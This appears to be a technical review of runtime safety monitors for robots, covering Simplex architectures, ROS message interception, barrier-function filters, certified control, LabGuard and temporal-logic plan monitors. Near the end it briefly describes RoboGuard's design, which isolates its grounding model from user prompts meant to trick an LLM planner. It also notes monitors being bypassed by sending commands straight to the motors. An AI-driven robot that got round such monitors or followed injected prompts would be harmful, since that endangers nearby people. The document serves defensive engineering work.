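Sometimes nobody can verify the backup controller in advance either. For example, steering several robots out of each other's way is harder to analyse than braking in a straight line. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do the check while the system is running instead of at the design stage.

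At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds commands that should then bring the robot to safety. A decision module simulates the combined sequence. If the robot stays safe throughout and can remain safe indefinitely at the end, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module discards it and carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

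For the laboratory robot, a sequence could be "drive forward for one more step, then brake to a standstill". The robot leaves its dock with the sequence "stay here" stored, and from then on it always has an escape plan that has already passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that the first stored sequence is safe and the decision module accepts only safe ones. The proof is short because the module can replace a safe sequence only with another safe one.

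In a simulation of the black-box design, twelve robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The module fell back on a stored sequence ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a second study, groups of F-16s used a neural-network collision-avoidance system designed for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. The black-box design used the same networks and kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500.

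The runtime check also interfered less. With four aircraft, the original system was safe but made them swerve so widely that they stayed at least 5,342 feet apart. With the runtime check, the minimum separation was 1,600 feet and the detours were much smaller.

The decision module is now more complicated because it contains a simulator, and the proof depends on the accuracy of the simulator's model. In both studies, one system planned the movements of every robot or aircraft, which isn't possible for people in a crowded corridor. To provide a guarantee there, the laboratory robot's module would have to allow for the possibility that anyone in view may walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, which would give the same 3.20 m as before.

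### Safe-ROS: a verified monitor on shared hardware

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor for a robot that inspects nuclear sites, and published the code. The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled vehicle with a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. Standard ROS navigation software drives it from one inspection point to the next. The monitor's only rule is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

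Several programs work together to stop the robot. One converts the LiDAR's three-dimensional data into a flat scan. A Java program finds the smallest distance in the scan and, if it is below 5 cm, passes the belief "too close" to a small agent. The agent is written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that act on explicit beliefs and plans, and its only plan is to stop. It sends a message to a Python program between the navigation software and the motors, which replaces the speed commands with zero.

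Benjumea and colleagues used three tools to verify this design:

- FRET turned the requirement from structured English into temporal logic: G(*too_close* → F *stopped*), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".
- AJPF, a model checker for agents, explored every possible behaviour of the Gwendolen program and confirmed that it satisfies the formula.
- Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, proved that a model of the Python program outputs zero speed after a stop request and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

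These proofs establish less than the rule requires. AJPF cannot express time limits, so the formula uses "eventually" where the rule uses "immediately". The formula also concerns the agent's beliefs, and the agent believes it has stopped as soon as it has sent the message, so the proof would hold even if the motors never received that message.

The Dafny model also has a gap. A stop request only sets a flag, and the zero speed is not sent until the next speed command arrives. If the navigation software crashes and sends no more commands, nothing in the model stops the wheels. The robot would then stop only if its base halts by itself when commands stop arriving.

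In simulation, the robot toured three inspection points in a nuclear waste store. The monitor intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot away from unsafe areas, but it still intervened several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They don't report the number of trials or the stopping distances, and they leave fault injection to future work. The tests show that the monitor catches the navigation software's mistakes when the monitor's own parts are working.

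The monitor does worse on the test for hidden links. It runs on the same computer as the navigation software, uses the same LiDAR, and reads its distances from the robot's own message stream, after the conversion program has processed them. If that program hangs, the monitor receives no scans, never forms the belief "too close", and does not stop the robot. If the program drops a low obstacle from the scan, both the navigation software and the monitor miss it. The monitor's logic is separate, since it runs in Java outside ROS, while the navigation stack uses Python and C++.

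Benjumea and colleagues say they shared the hardware for practical reasons, and that a final version should have separate computers and redundant sensors. They note that a hardware cut-off could do the monitor's present job, but they chose a programmable agent because they want it to do more later, such as lead the robot back to a door along waypoints stored in the safety system. The laboratory robot would need this ability if somebody closed the cold store while it was inside.

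A builder who copies the rule should recalculate the distance. With the laboratory robot's brakes and reaction time, 5 cm is enough only below 0.17 m/s, and only if the obstacle is stationary. The scanner also measures distances from its own position, so the threshold must include the distance from the scanner to the edge of the robot.

### Proving what a sensor will detect

Every calculation so far assumes that the monitor detects the obstacle at the required distance. Nobody can yet prove this for a neural network. Bansal, Kim and colleagues list four fatal crashes involving automated driving in which the system did not detect an obstacle or, in one case, disregarded a pedestrian after reclassifying them. Perception Simplex, their design for driverless cars, adds a second detector that does not classify objects, because avoiding a collision only requires knowing that something solid is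 there and how far away it is.

The second detector uses plain geometry. A LiDAR sends out a stack of beams, and the lowest ones hit the road in front of the car. The software compares the points where neighbouring beams land. On a flat road the slope from one point to the next is close to zero, and where it changes by more than 10° the software concludes that the beam has hit an obstacle. The group worked out in an earlier paper, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which obstacles this method is certain to find. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is always detected if

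*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the sensor and its position (*a* here is a slope and has nothing to do with braking). The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be.

To get a speed limit from this bound, the designer chooses the lowest obstacle that the car must avoid, calculates the distance at which detection is certain, and puts that distance into the formula for the recovery region. In the group's simulation, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for the rear of a saloon car, 75 cm high. Working backwards from that limit gives a stopping distance of about 21 m, so most of the LiDAR's 100 m range adds nothing to the guarantee.

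The monitor compares its own list of obstacles with the main controller's and brakes if the main controller has missed one that the car could hit within its stopping time. In 2,400 simulated runs, Bansal and colleagues compared a car using this monitor with one that brakes from the start. The outcomes were identical below the speed limit, but the monitored car had more collisions above it.

They also tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison marked 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the software had split in two, which left no real misses. This is good evidence, though the researchers who judged the doubtful cases had also built the system.

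The bound depends on several conditions that a laboratory building would violate. The beams must return from whatever they hit, and they may not return from a glass door. At least one beam must land on the floor in front of the obstacle, so the robot needs another sensor to detect anything very close. The obstacle must also stand still or move away. If a colleague is walking towards the robot, the builder has to add that person's movement, as in the 3.20 m calculation.

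### When the monitor may use the main controller's information

Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, which is often unnecessary. Its monitor has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. The main controller has that information, but safety standards usually forbid a verified monitor from relying on unverified software. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this separation in two ways.

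The first is a request to recompute. When the main controller proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the constraint that the action would violate, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requests another proposal. If the new one passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise the monitor brakes. As long as the exchange leaves enough time to brake, this is safe, because every action that reaches the motors has either passed the check or come from the backup controller. In a simulation with an undetected obstacle in the car's lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%), mostly because some planners changed lanes early enough. In a different simulator, where the main controller could not accept such requests, the monitored car stopped safely in every run but never finished the route.

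The second change lets the monitor use some of the main controller's data. Whether it may do so depends on how the source of the data relates to the function that the monitor guards, which here is obstacle detection:

- If neither depends on the other's output, the monitor may use the data. Lane detection is the paper's example.
- If obstacle detection depends on the source, the monitor may not use it, because one fault could then mislead both.
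- If the source depends on obstacle detection, as a route planner does, the paper excludes it for now, because the data would run in a circle.

The Safe-ROS monitor, as built, would not meet the second of these rules. Its conversion program supplies data to both the monitor and the navigation software, so a single fault in that program can leave both without usable data.

When the monitor has lane data, it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for obstacles in the next lane, and ignores the rest. With an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the car completed the route in seven of ten runs, compared with one of ten under Perception Simplex. No car collided. The successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for a car without a monitor.

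Synergistic Simplex provably keeps the guarantee of Perception Simplex, but only when obstacle detection is the sole function that fails. Suppose the main controller misses a van ahead, and its lane detection wrongly places the van in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex would only release the throttle.

The paper gives formulas for the added risk. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane fault causes an accident by itself, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle causes one when there is no monitor, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the monitor. When both faults occur, the risk of an accident is *f*₁ under Perception Simplex and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) under Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the risk is 20% under Perception Simplex, 56% under Synergistic Simplex and 92% without a monitor.

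How much this matters depends on how often the lane data and the obstacle detections fail together. In the experiment, a single neural network, TransFuser++, produced both, so a fault in the network or a dirty camera could corrupt them at the same time. The paper still defines them as independent because neither output depends on the other. Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection throughout, so their trials did not include joint failures.

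For the laboratory robot, a stricter rule would avoid the problem by letting the monitor use the main controller's data only to become more cautious. If the main controller's map marks the cold store as closed, the monitor can stop the robot at the door, and an error in the map would at worst delay an errand. If the map marks something ahead as a pillar, the monitor should still treat it as a person, because the map may be out of date and somebody may be standing there.

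## Building a monitor inside the command channel

A monitor in the command channel can reject an errand to the closed cold store and let the robot carry on with the next one, or keep the gripper shut while the wheels turn. A monitor that can only cut the drive power can do neither, because it must respond to every hazard in the same way. However, an in-channel monitor usually shares a computer, a message system and sensor data with the software it checks.

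### Where to intercept

On the laboratory robot, "fetch box 12" changes form several times before it reaches the motors, and a builder can intercept it at any stage:

| Position | What passes through | What the monitor can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between planner and task execution | Goals such as "drive to the cold store" or "open the gripper" | Reject a goal, cancel a running one, prompt a new plan | How the robot carries out the goal, such as its speed round a corner |
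| Between software components | Paths, joint positions, lists of detected objects | Drop, delay or correct a message | Data that the components exchange by another route |
| Just before the motors | Wheel speeds and joint movements, many times a second | Reduce a speed or set it to zero | The purpose of the movement |

A monitor that intercepts a command early leaves the robot more alternatives. If it rejects "drive to the cold store" while the robot is at its dock, the robot can start another errand, whereas setting the speed to zero at the door leaves the robot blocking the doorway. But software further down the channel can turn an acceptable goal into a dangerous movement, and only a monitor just before the motors can catch mistakes from all the software above it.

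Nav2, a widely used navigation package for ROS 2, includes a monitor for this last position. It passes the speed command on unchanged, scales it down or replaces it with zero, depending on what the sensors detect in zones around the robot. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, the monitor takes sensor data directly and bypasses the map and the path planner. However, it is a ROS program that shares a message system, and often a scanner, with the navigation software, so a builder should not count it as an independent monitor, even though Nav2 calls it an "independent safety node".

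### R2C: checking the planner's requests

*Dependable execution control for autonomous robots* (Py and Ingrand, 2004) places a monitor, which became known as R2C, between the planner and the modules that carry out the planner's requests. Its designers describe which system states are acceptable and which are dangerous, and model checking turns this description into a controller that blocks any request leading to a forbidden state.

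R2C stores its rules in a structure similar to an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. On one path for the laboratory robot, R2C might check whether the request is to extend the arm and whether the base is moving, and reject the request if both are true. No path can contain more questions than there are variables, so every check finishes within a known time. The designers can also verify the structure against rules about order before the robot runs.

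A request can be harmless when the robot accepts it and become dangerous later, so R2C could also interrupt functions already running. Py and Ingrand report that in trials on the laboratory's mobile robots, R2C caught design errors in the planning software that would have had disastrous consequences.

After a rejection, the planner's current plan no longer works. The LAAS planner, IxTeT, then generates a new one, as Durand, Godary-Dejean and colleagues describe in *Using Adaptive Control Architecture to enhance Autonomous Mobile Robot Reliability*. However, R2C could not control what happened inside a module. If the driving module had computed a path through a shelf, R2C would still have approved the request to drive.

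### ROSRV and ROSMonitoring: intercepting messages

R2C was part of one laboratory's software. ROS gave developers a more general place to intercept messages, because its programs, called nodes, communicate by publishing messages on named channels called topics. In the first version of ROS, a central program called the master told each subscriber where to find the publisher, and the two then communicated directly.

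*ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014) uses this introduction to insert a monitor, by putting a program called RVMaster in front of the real master. When a subscriber requests the publisher's address, RVMaster supplies a monitor's address instead, so every message passes through the monitor and neither node needs any changes. A firewall blocks direct access to the real master.

The test vehicle was the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun that could shoot the vehicle itself. One monitor read the gun's angle from one topic and, if the angle was unsafe, dropped the trigger message on another topic. A monitor could also alter a message, for example by lowering an acceleration that would tip the vehicle over.

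ROSRV depended on one release of ROS, whose support ended in 2014. Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues replaced its method with a simpler one in *ROSMonitoring* (2020). If one node publishes on the topic "chatter" and another listens there, ROSMonitoring changes the publisher's launch file so that the publisher uses "chatter_mon" instead. The monitor listens on "chatter_mon" and republishes acceptable messages on "chatter".

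The monitor sends each message to a separate program, the oracle, which checks whether it is acceptable, and waits for the result. Because the oracle is separate, developers can write rules in any formal language for which an oracle exists. In a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover, the rule capped the speed at 10 for turns and 15 for straight driving, and the monitor discarded faster commands that could have rolled the rover over.

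Rules that involve several topics raise another problem, because messages can arrive out of order. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the battery software of a firefighting drone. The monitor often received a battery status before the measurement it was based on, and wrongly reported a violation.

They fixed this by holding messages back until at least one had arrived on every monitored channel, then releasing the oldest. This made all the verdicts correct, but messages piled up whenever one channel was quiet. The channel for changing the warning lights, for example, carried no messages until the battery fell to 40%. Holding messages back can also cause a deadlock, in which the monitor waits for a message that another node cannot send until it receives one the monitor is holding. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues recommend ordering messages only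 in systems where timing matters less than accuracy, so the method is unsuitable for stopping a robot in front of a person.

### Rejecting whole actions in ROS 2

ROS 2 has no master. It handles long-running tasks, such as driving to a room, with "actions", each made up of three request-and-reply services and two topics. If a monitor drops a goal without replying, the program that sent the goal is left waiting.

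*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the tool to respond correctly at each stage of a goal. If a goal breaks a rule before it reaches the program that would carry it out, the monitor sends back a rejection. If that program has already accepted the goal, the monitor must send a cancellation, because blocking only the progress reports would leave the robot driving.

They tested this on a simulated mobile base with an arm, where one software package drives and another moves the arm. Neither package has the full state of the robot. Three rules connect them:

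- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- No new arm movement may start while the robot is driving to a goal.
- The gripper may not open while the robot is driving to a goal.

The robot carried a box on a five-metre drive, and the test program sent a request to open the gripper two metres in. The robot dropped the box without the monitor, but held it and continued driving when the monitor was running.

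These rules apply to requests, which leaves a gap. If a request to extend the arm arrives just before a request to drive, the arm may still be folded when the monitor checks the second request. Both requests pass, and the arm then extends while the robot is moving. The monitor can close this gap by also rejecting any request to drive that arrives while an arm movement is under way.

### What interception costs

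ROSMonitoring's oracle handles messages one at a time to keep them in order. In the 2020 tests, 1,000 messages a second caused no noticeable slowdown. At 5,000, a single monitor added about 270% overhead, and splitting the messages among ten monitors reduced this to about 9%. At 10,000, ten monitors could not process the messages fast enough.

The current figures for ROS 2 actions come from 76,000 test runs by Paltrinieri and Ferrando. With one pair of programs exchanging goals, monitoring added about 5 to 8 ms per action. Across all settings, the monitored runs took a median of 6.5 times as long, but the actions only computed short number sequences and took a few milliseconds without monitoring. That delay would hardly matter on a 30-second drive, though monitoring adds more time if the drive sends many progress reports. The oracle in these tests approved everything without checking a rule,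 and the programs sent only one goal at a time, so a real system could be slower.

Percentages can mislead here. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, note that another tool, RoboSC, lengthens the average controller cycle by about 957%, which is only 33.5 microseconds. For a moving robot, it is more useful to convert the delay into distance:

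| Monitor | Load | Added delay | Distance at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSRV | More than ten nodes | A few milliseconds per message | About 1 cm or less |
| ROSMonitoring, 2020 | 1,000 messages a second | Under 1 ms | About 1 mm |
| ROSMonitoring, 2020 | 5,000 messages a second | Up to 5 s | Up to 6 m |
| RoboSC | One controller cycle | 33.5 microseconds | 0.04 mm |
| ROSMonitoring for actions, 2026 | One short action | 5 to 8 ms | Up to 1 cm |

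### Editing a speed with a control barrier function

A safety filter outputs the safe command closest to the one the main controller issued. If a commanded speed is too high, for example, the filter lowers it to a safe speed, which is less crude than blocking the command. The filter leaves the main controller in charge, whereas Simplex hands control to a backup controller.

Many filters use a control barrier function to determine what is safe. This is a number *h*, calculated from the robot's state, that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

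d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a gain that the designer chooses. The robot may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer.

Suppose the laboratory robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, then *h* = *d* − 0.5. When the robot moves straight toward a person who is standing still, *h* falls at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5). With a gain *γ* of 1 per second, the speed limit in metres per second is *d* − 0.5. If the person is 1.2 m away and the main controller commands 1.2 m/s, the filter reduces the command to 0.7 m/s.

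If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks by that much as well, and the limit falls to *d* − 2.1:

| Distance | Speed limit, person standing | Speed limit, person approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 m | 2.8 m/s (no effect) | 1.2 m/s |
| 2.1 m | 1.6 m/s (no effect) | 0 |
| 1.2 m | 0.7 m/s | −0.9 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | −1.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | −1.6 m/s |

A negative limit means that the robot must reverse. If it has no rear sensor and may not reverse, the filter has no acceptable command once the person is closer than 2.1 m. If it can reverse at 1.2 m/s, that distance drops to 0.9 m. From there, the person still gains on the robot at 0.4 m/s and enters the 0.5 m zone a second later.

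Strictly speaking, *h* = *d* − 0.5 is then not a valid control barrier function, because the definition requires that in every safe state the robot can carry out some command that meets the condition. The designer needs a rule that the robot can follow, such as standing still by the time anyone comes within 0.5 m. At top speed, the robot must then start reacting when a person is 3.7 m away, which is the 3.20 m from the earlier calculation plus the 0.5 m.

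The simple filter would not slow the robot until it was 3.3 m from the person, and would then require braking at 2.8 m/s², almost three times what the brakes can do. The same problem can arise with a stationary person. If someone steps out of a doorway and stands 1.2 m in front of the robot while it is travelling at top speed, the robot needs 0.96 m to stop, so no command from the filter can keep it more than 24 cm away. The barrier function therefore has to account for the robot's speed, reaction time and brakes as well as the distance. The filter also needs a fallback, such as full braking, for states in which no command meets its safety condition.

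Researchers now put such filters on learned controllers. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes several for vision-language-action models, including one that prevents collisions by restricting the model's actions while the robot runs. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares a filter that switches controllers with one that edits actions in a hardware experiment. Without a filter, a robot arm always lifted a bag and spilled its contents. The switching filter largely prevented the lifting but also allowed little movement along the table. The editing filter removed the unsafe parts of each action, and the arm slid the bag along the table. However, the editing filter's barrier function was learned from data, so it offers no guarantee like the one a designer can derive from the brakes.

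### Certified Control: demanding evidence

A filter also needs a correct value for *d*. If the perception software misses the person, the filter will approve full speed.

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that a driverless car's monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and still prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. They doubt that a monitor with its own perception can do all three. In falling snow, for example, a simple monitor either brakes for snowflakes or ignores so many laser reflections that it could miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is hard to verify. Perception Simplex, which came a year later, has a verifiable detector, but its tests on recorded drives were in clear weather, and its monitor may brake unnecessarily.

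In Certified Control, the main controller does the difficult work and the monitor checks the result. With each proposed action, the controller must submit a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors digitally sign their readings, so the controller can choose which readings to include but cannot forge them.

To show that the lane ahead is clear, the controller removes the laser points it attributes to snow and submits the rest. The monitor then checks that:

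- every remaining point is at least the stopping distance away,
- the points reach both edges of the lane, and its top and bottom,
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set size.

If all three conditions hold, no object that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. A controller that mistakes an obstacle for snow will leave a hole in the points, so the monitor will reject the certificate.

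The researchers tested this on a model car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. In the confetti, the monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. When the researchers altered the controller to discard the points on the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor is 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the researchers proved it correct by hand.

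The laboratory robot's language model could select the readings for a certificate, because the monitor's check does not depend on how the controller chose them. But a tall, thin object such as the pole of a lamp stand could fit between the measured points. A laser beam can also pass through a glass door and return from the wall behind it, and that reading would count as evidence of a clear path. Because people walk, the certificate would also have to cover 3.20 m at top speed.

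A bug in the controller can also stop the robot unnecessarily, by producing a bad certificate for a safe action. Jackson and colleagues consider this acceptable unless stopping is itself risky. They see a more basic limit in that a controller that uses a single neural network to turn sensor data into motor commands may have no logical argument for the monitor to check.

### LabGuard: compiling laboratory rules

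Laboratories already have written rules for hazards that a laser scan cannot detect, such as bleach in a beaker. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turns these rules into monitors in the command channel for learned controllers.

A language model translates each rule into a form with six fields. For "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations", in a rule about hydrochloric acid, the fields are:

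| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Intervention | Block |

A compiler checks the form and turns it into a monitor, or rejects it if no suitable type of check exists. At each control step, the monitors compare the proposed action with the state of the robot and the containers, then pass, modify or block the action. The language model does not run while the robot is operating, so it adds no delay and cannot reinterpret a rule during a task.

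The developers trained and tested the translator on 812 examples, which they wrote by rephrasing 203 rules. On rules from an unfamiliar source, it reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time, although this measure can count equivalent wordings as errors. It was better at identifying which actions a rule applies to.

Yang and colleagues then attached the monitors to ACT, a controller that learns from demonstrations, in a simulated laboratory. The monitors intervened in 0.07% to 0.42% of control steps, and average success rose in all 14 tasks:

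| Task | Success without LabGuard | Success with LabGuard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 94.3% | 95.0% | 0.12% |
| Pour | 50.0% | 56.7% | 0.31% |
| Heat a liquid | 33.3% | 46.7% | 0.29% |
| Clean a beaker | 8.3% | 15.0% | 0.42% |

This is good evidence that the monitors did not obstruct the work. The gains are uncertain because success rates varied between repetitions. For heating a liquid, for example, the standard deviation was 10 to 12 percentage points. A per-step intervention rate can also make interventions sound rarer than they are, since 0.3% amounts to one or two interventions in a 500-step episode.

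The evidence on safety is weaker. LabGuard logged 0.2 to 0.6 violations per episode in these tasks, but the monitors produced this log, so it includes only violations that their rules could detect. There is also no matching count for the runs without monitors. The paper's headline result, a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, compares monitors built with a basic translator to monitors built with the best one, so it does not show how much safer a robot is with monitors than without them.

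A separate test of pouring does make that comparison, using a deliberately weak controller. LabGuard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode and raised success from 10% to 40%. According to the appendix, the researchers scored each run by replaying it through the same kind of compiled checks that the monitors use, so a hazard without a rule would not have counted with or without LabGuard. The main text nevertheless describes the scoring as independent of the running monitors.

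In another test, LabGuard caught 41 of 70 scripted unsafe scenarios. It caught 54 when hand-written translations replaced the model's. The other 16 needed types of check that LabGuard does not have, such as tracking reactions that release heat.

### Commands that go around the monitor

An in-channel monitor protects the robot only from commands that pass through the monitor. ROSMonitoring redirects the publishers named in its configuration file, so a program added later can publish straight to the original topic. People also bypass monitors on purpose. In the robotics forum thread *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop*, Michael reports that after Nav2's monitor had stopped the robot, the only way he had found to move it again was to send speed commands directly to the robot.

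Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* describes a setting that makes the monitor stop sending zero-speed commands after a timeout, partly so that another system can move the robot away from an obstacle. That system's commands then need their own check. For the laboratory robot, the builder could make the motor driver accept commands only from the monitor, since an attacker could use any other route left open. The builder could also provide a slow reversing mode whose commands pass through the monitor.

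### Late messages and old data

Even if the monitor's average delay is a few milliseconds, its worst-case delay could be much longer. For example, a busy camera program could delay the monitor just as a person enters the corridor. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes methods for verifying delays caused by ROS scheduling, the operating system interrupting a program, and limited computing resources.

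The monitor can delay the main controller's command to stop if thousands of other messages are waiting to be checked first. Where standing still is safe, a stop command should skip the queue. Other commands need a deadline, and if the monitor hasn't checked a command by then, it should block the command and brake the robot.

Old data is harder to notice because the monitor still responds on time. In ROSRV's published example, the monitor stores the result of its latest check of the gun's angle but never checks how old that result is. If the angle messages stop while the gun keeps turning, the monitor can approve a shot at the vehicle itself. The Nav2 tutorial *Using Collision Monitor* sets the maximum age of sensor data to 5 seconds. The laboratory robot travels 6 m in that time at top speed, so a builder who copies the tutorial's settings should change this value first.

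### When the monitor crashes or has the wrong facts

If the monitor crashes, no new commands reach the motors, but the wheels may keep turning at the last commanded speed. ROS's *nav2 velocity smoother* describes a program that sends a zero-speed command when no commands have arrived for a set time, 1 second in its example. In the tutorial's arrangement, this program's commands pass through the collision monitor, so the zero-speed command would not reach the motors if the monitor had crashed. The timeout therefore has to be in the motor driver, where it also works if the whole message system fails.

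A monitor can also apply a correct rule to a wrong description of the world. LabGuard updates its record of each container after every approved action. A simulator can supply the exact contents, but in a real laboratory a colleague might pour bleach into a beaker by hand. The monitor would then let the robot add acid, because its record would still list the beaker as empty.

Position errors have the same effect. If the laboratory robot's navigation software places it one door too far along the corridor, the robot may enter the closed cold store, with the monitor approving every command because it uses the same position. If the monitor independently read a marker on each door frame, it would detect the error before the robot went in.

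## Checking a plan against written rules

A kitchen robot plans to turn on the burner and then put napkins beside the stove. Each step alone is harmless in a tidy kitchen. Chen, Miao and colleagues point out in *PlanGuard* (2026) that a monitor checking each step against the kitchen's initial state will approve both, and the napkins may then catch fire.

A plan monitor has the whole sequence of steps and can work out the state of the kitchen after each one, but it needs a standard to judge the plan by. Some monitors use a learned model to judge the plan, but the model can miss this hazard. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a model approved the instruction "Turn on the warming tray and put the napkins out" as typical and safe. Other monitors use written rules, which a program applies the same way every time.

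An older safeguard is to keep a second planner, built differently from the first, in reserve. This helps when the first planner crashes or finds no plan, but the system still needs a way to recognise a bad plan. Both planners may also make the same mistake, such as putting napkins beside a stove because their description of the kitchen leaves out heat.

### Turning a rule into an automaton

The rule for the kitchen is that napkins must never be beside a burner that is on. In temporal logic, this is

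G ¬(*burner on* ∧ *napkins near*)

where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The plan is a list of actions, so the monitor has to keep track of how each action changes these two facts. It can do this with a finite automaton, which is a set of states and a table of the moves between them:

| Current state | Turn burner on | Turn burner off | Put napkins by stove | Take napkins away |
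|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Burner on | Clear | Napkins near | Clear |
| Burner on | Burner on | Clear | Violation | Burner on |
| Napkins near | Violation | Napkins near | Napkins near | Clear |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The monitor starts in the state "clear" and reads the plan one action at a time. The first step moves the automaton to "burner on" and the second moves it to "violation", which no later action can undo. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. The monitor rejects the plan before the robot has touched anything. It would also reject the two steps in reverse order, but would accept a plan that turns the burner off in between. (A real burner stays hot for a while, so a careful designer would replace "on" with "hot".)

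The wording of a rule can determine whether it catches the hazard. *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of household tasks, includes the principle that no flammable materials may be nearby before the robot operates a burner, and checks this when the robot turns the burner on. In the example, the napkins arrive after the burner is on, so the plan would pass that check.

The same method works for the laboratory robot, which must not carry solvent while it waits beside a hotplate, and for several robots at once. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) applies it to assembly plans for up to four robots and six parts, with rules about which task comes first and which tasks must never overlap.

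### Rules that only the end of a plan can settle

Another sensible rule is that a burner turned on is later turned off:

G(*turn on* → F *turn off*)

where F means "eventually". No beginning of a plan can break this rule for good, because the robot could always turn the burner off in the next step. The verdict has to wait until the plan ends.

Classical temporal logic describes runs that never end, so it would wait forever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use a version for finite sequences and give each rule one of four verdicts: satisfied or violated, in each case either for now or permanently. For a plan to boil water, the verdicts on the two rules develop like this:

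| Latest step | No napkins beside a lit burner | Burner later turned off |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| Turn burner on | Satisfied for now | Violated for now |
| Boil water | Satisfied for now | Violated for now |
| Turn burner off | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| End of plan | Satisfied permanently | Satisfied permanently |

If the plan ended after the water boiled, the second rule would be permanently violated.

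A monitor that receives the complete plan in advance can check the last row and reject any plan that leaves the burner on. A monitor that follows the robot during the run has to wait for the end, and a fire may start before it reaches a verdict. Adding a deadline to the rule solves this by limiting the wait. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) gives the example of an instruction that the recipient must read back within 30 seconds. The verdict stays open during those 30 seconds, and if the recipient hasn't read the instruction back by then, the monitor reports a violation.

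Even with a deadline, the planner could crash while the water is boiling. The design by Abate and colleagues guards against this with a stored escape plan, much like the black-box Simplex architecture. In the kitchen, the robot could turn the burner on only after storing commands to turn it off in time.

### RoboGuard: fitting general rules to a map

A designer cannot write a formula such as "never go to region 7" for a building that the robot has yet to map, and people usually state rules in general terms, such as "avoid hazardous areas". Connecting the words of a rule to particular places and objects is called grounding. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a language model for this. Their system, RoboGuard, works in two stages.

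Before the robot starts, the designer supplies the rules in plain English and a list of the robot's commands. During the run, the language model also receives the robot's current map. Regions on the map are places the robot can drive to, and each object is linked to the regions from which the robot can reach it. The model goes through the rules one by one, reasons step by step about how each applies to this map, and writes formulas. If the laboratory robot's map had a warning sign linked to the cold store, the model could turn "avoid hazardous areas" into G ¬*goto(cold_store)*.

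This model never receives the user's request, so a prompt that tricks the planner cannot reach it directly. Ravichandran and colleagues call this model the "root of trust".

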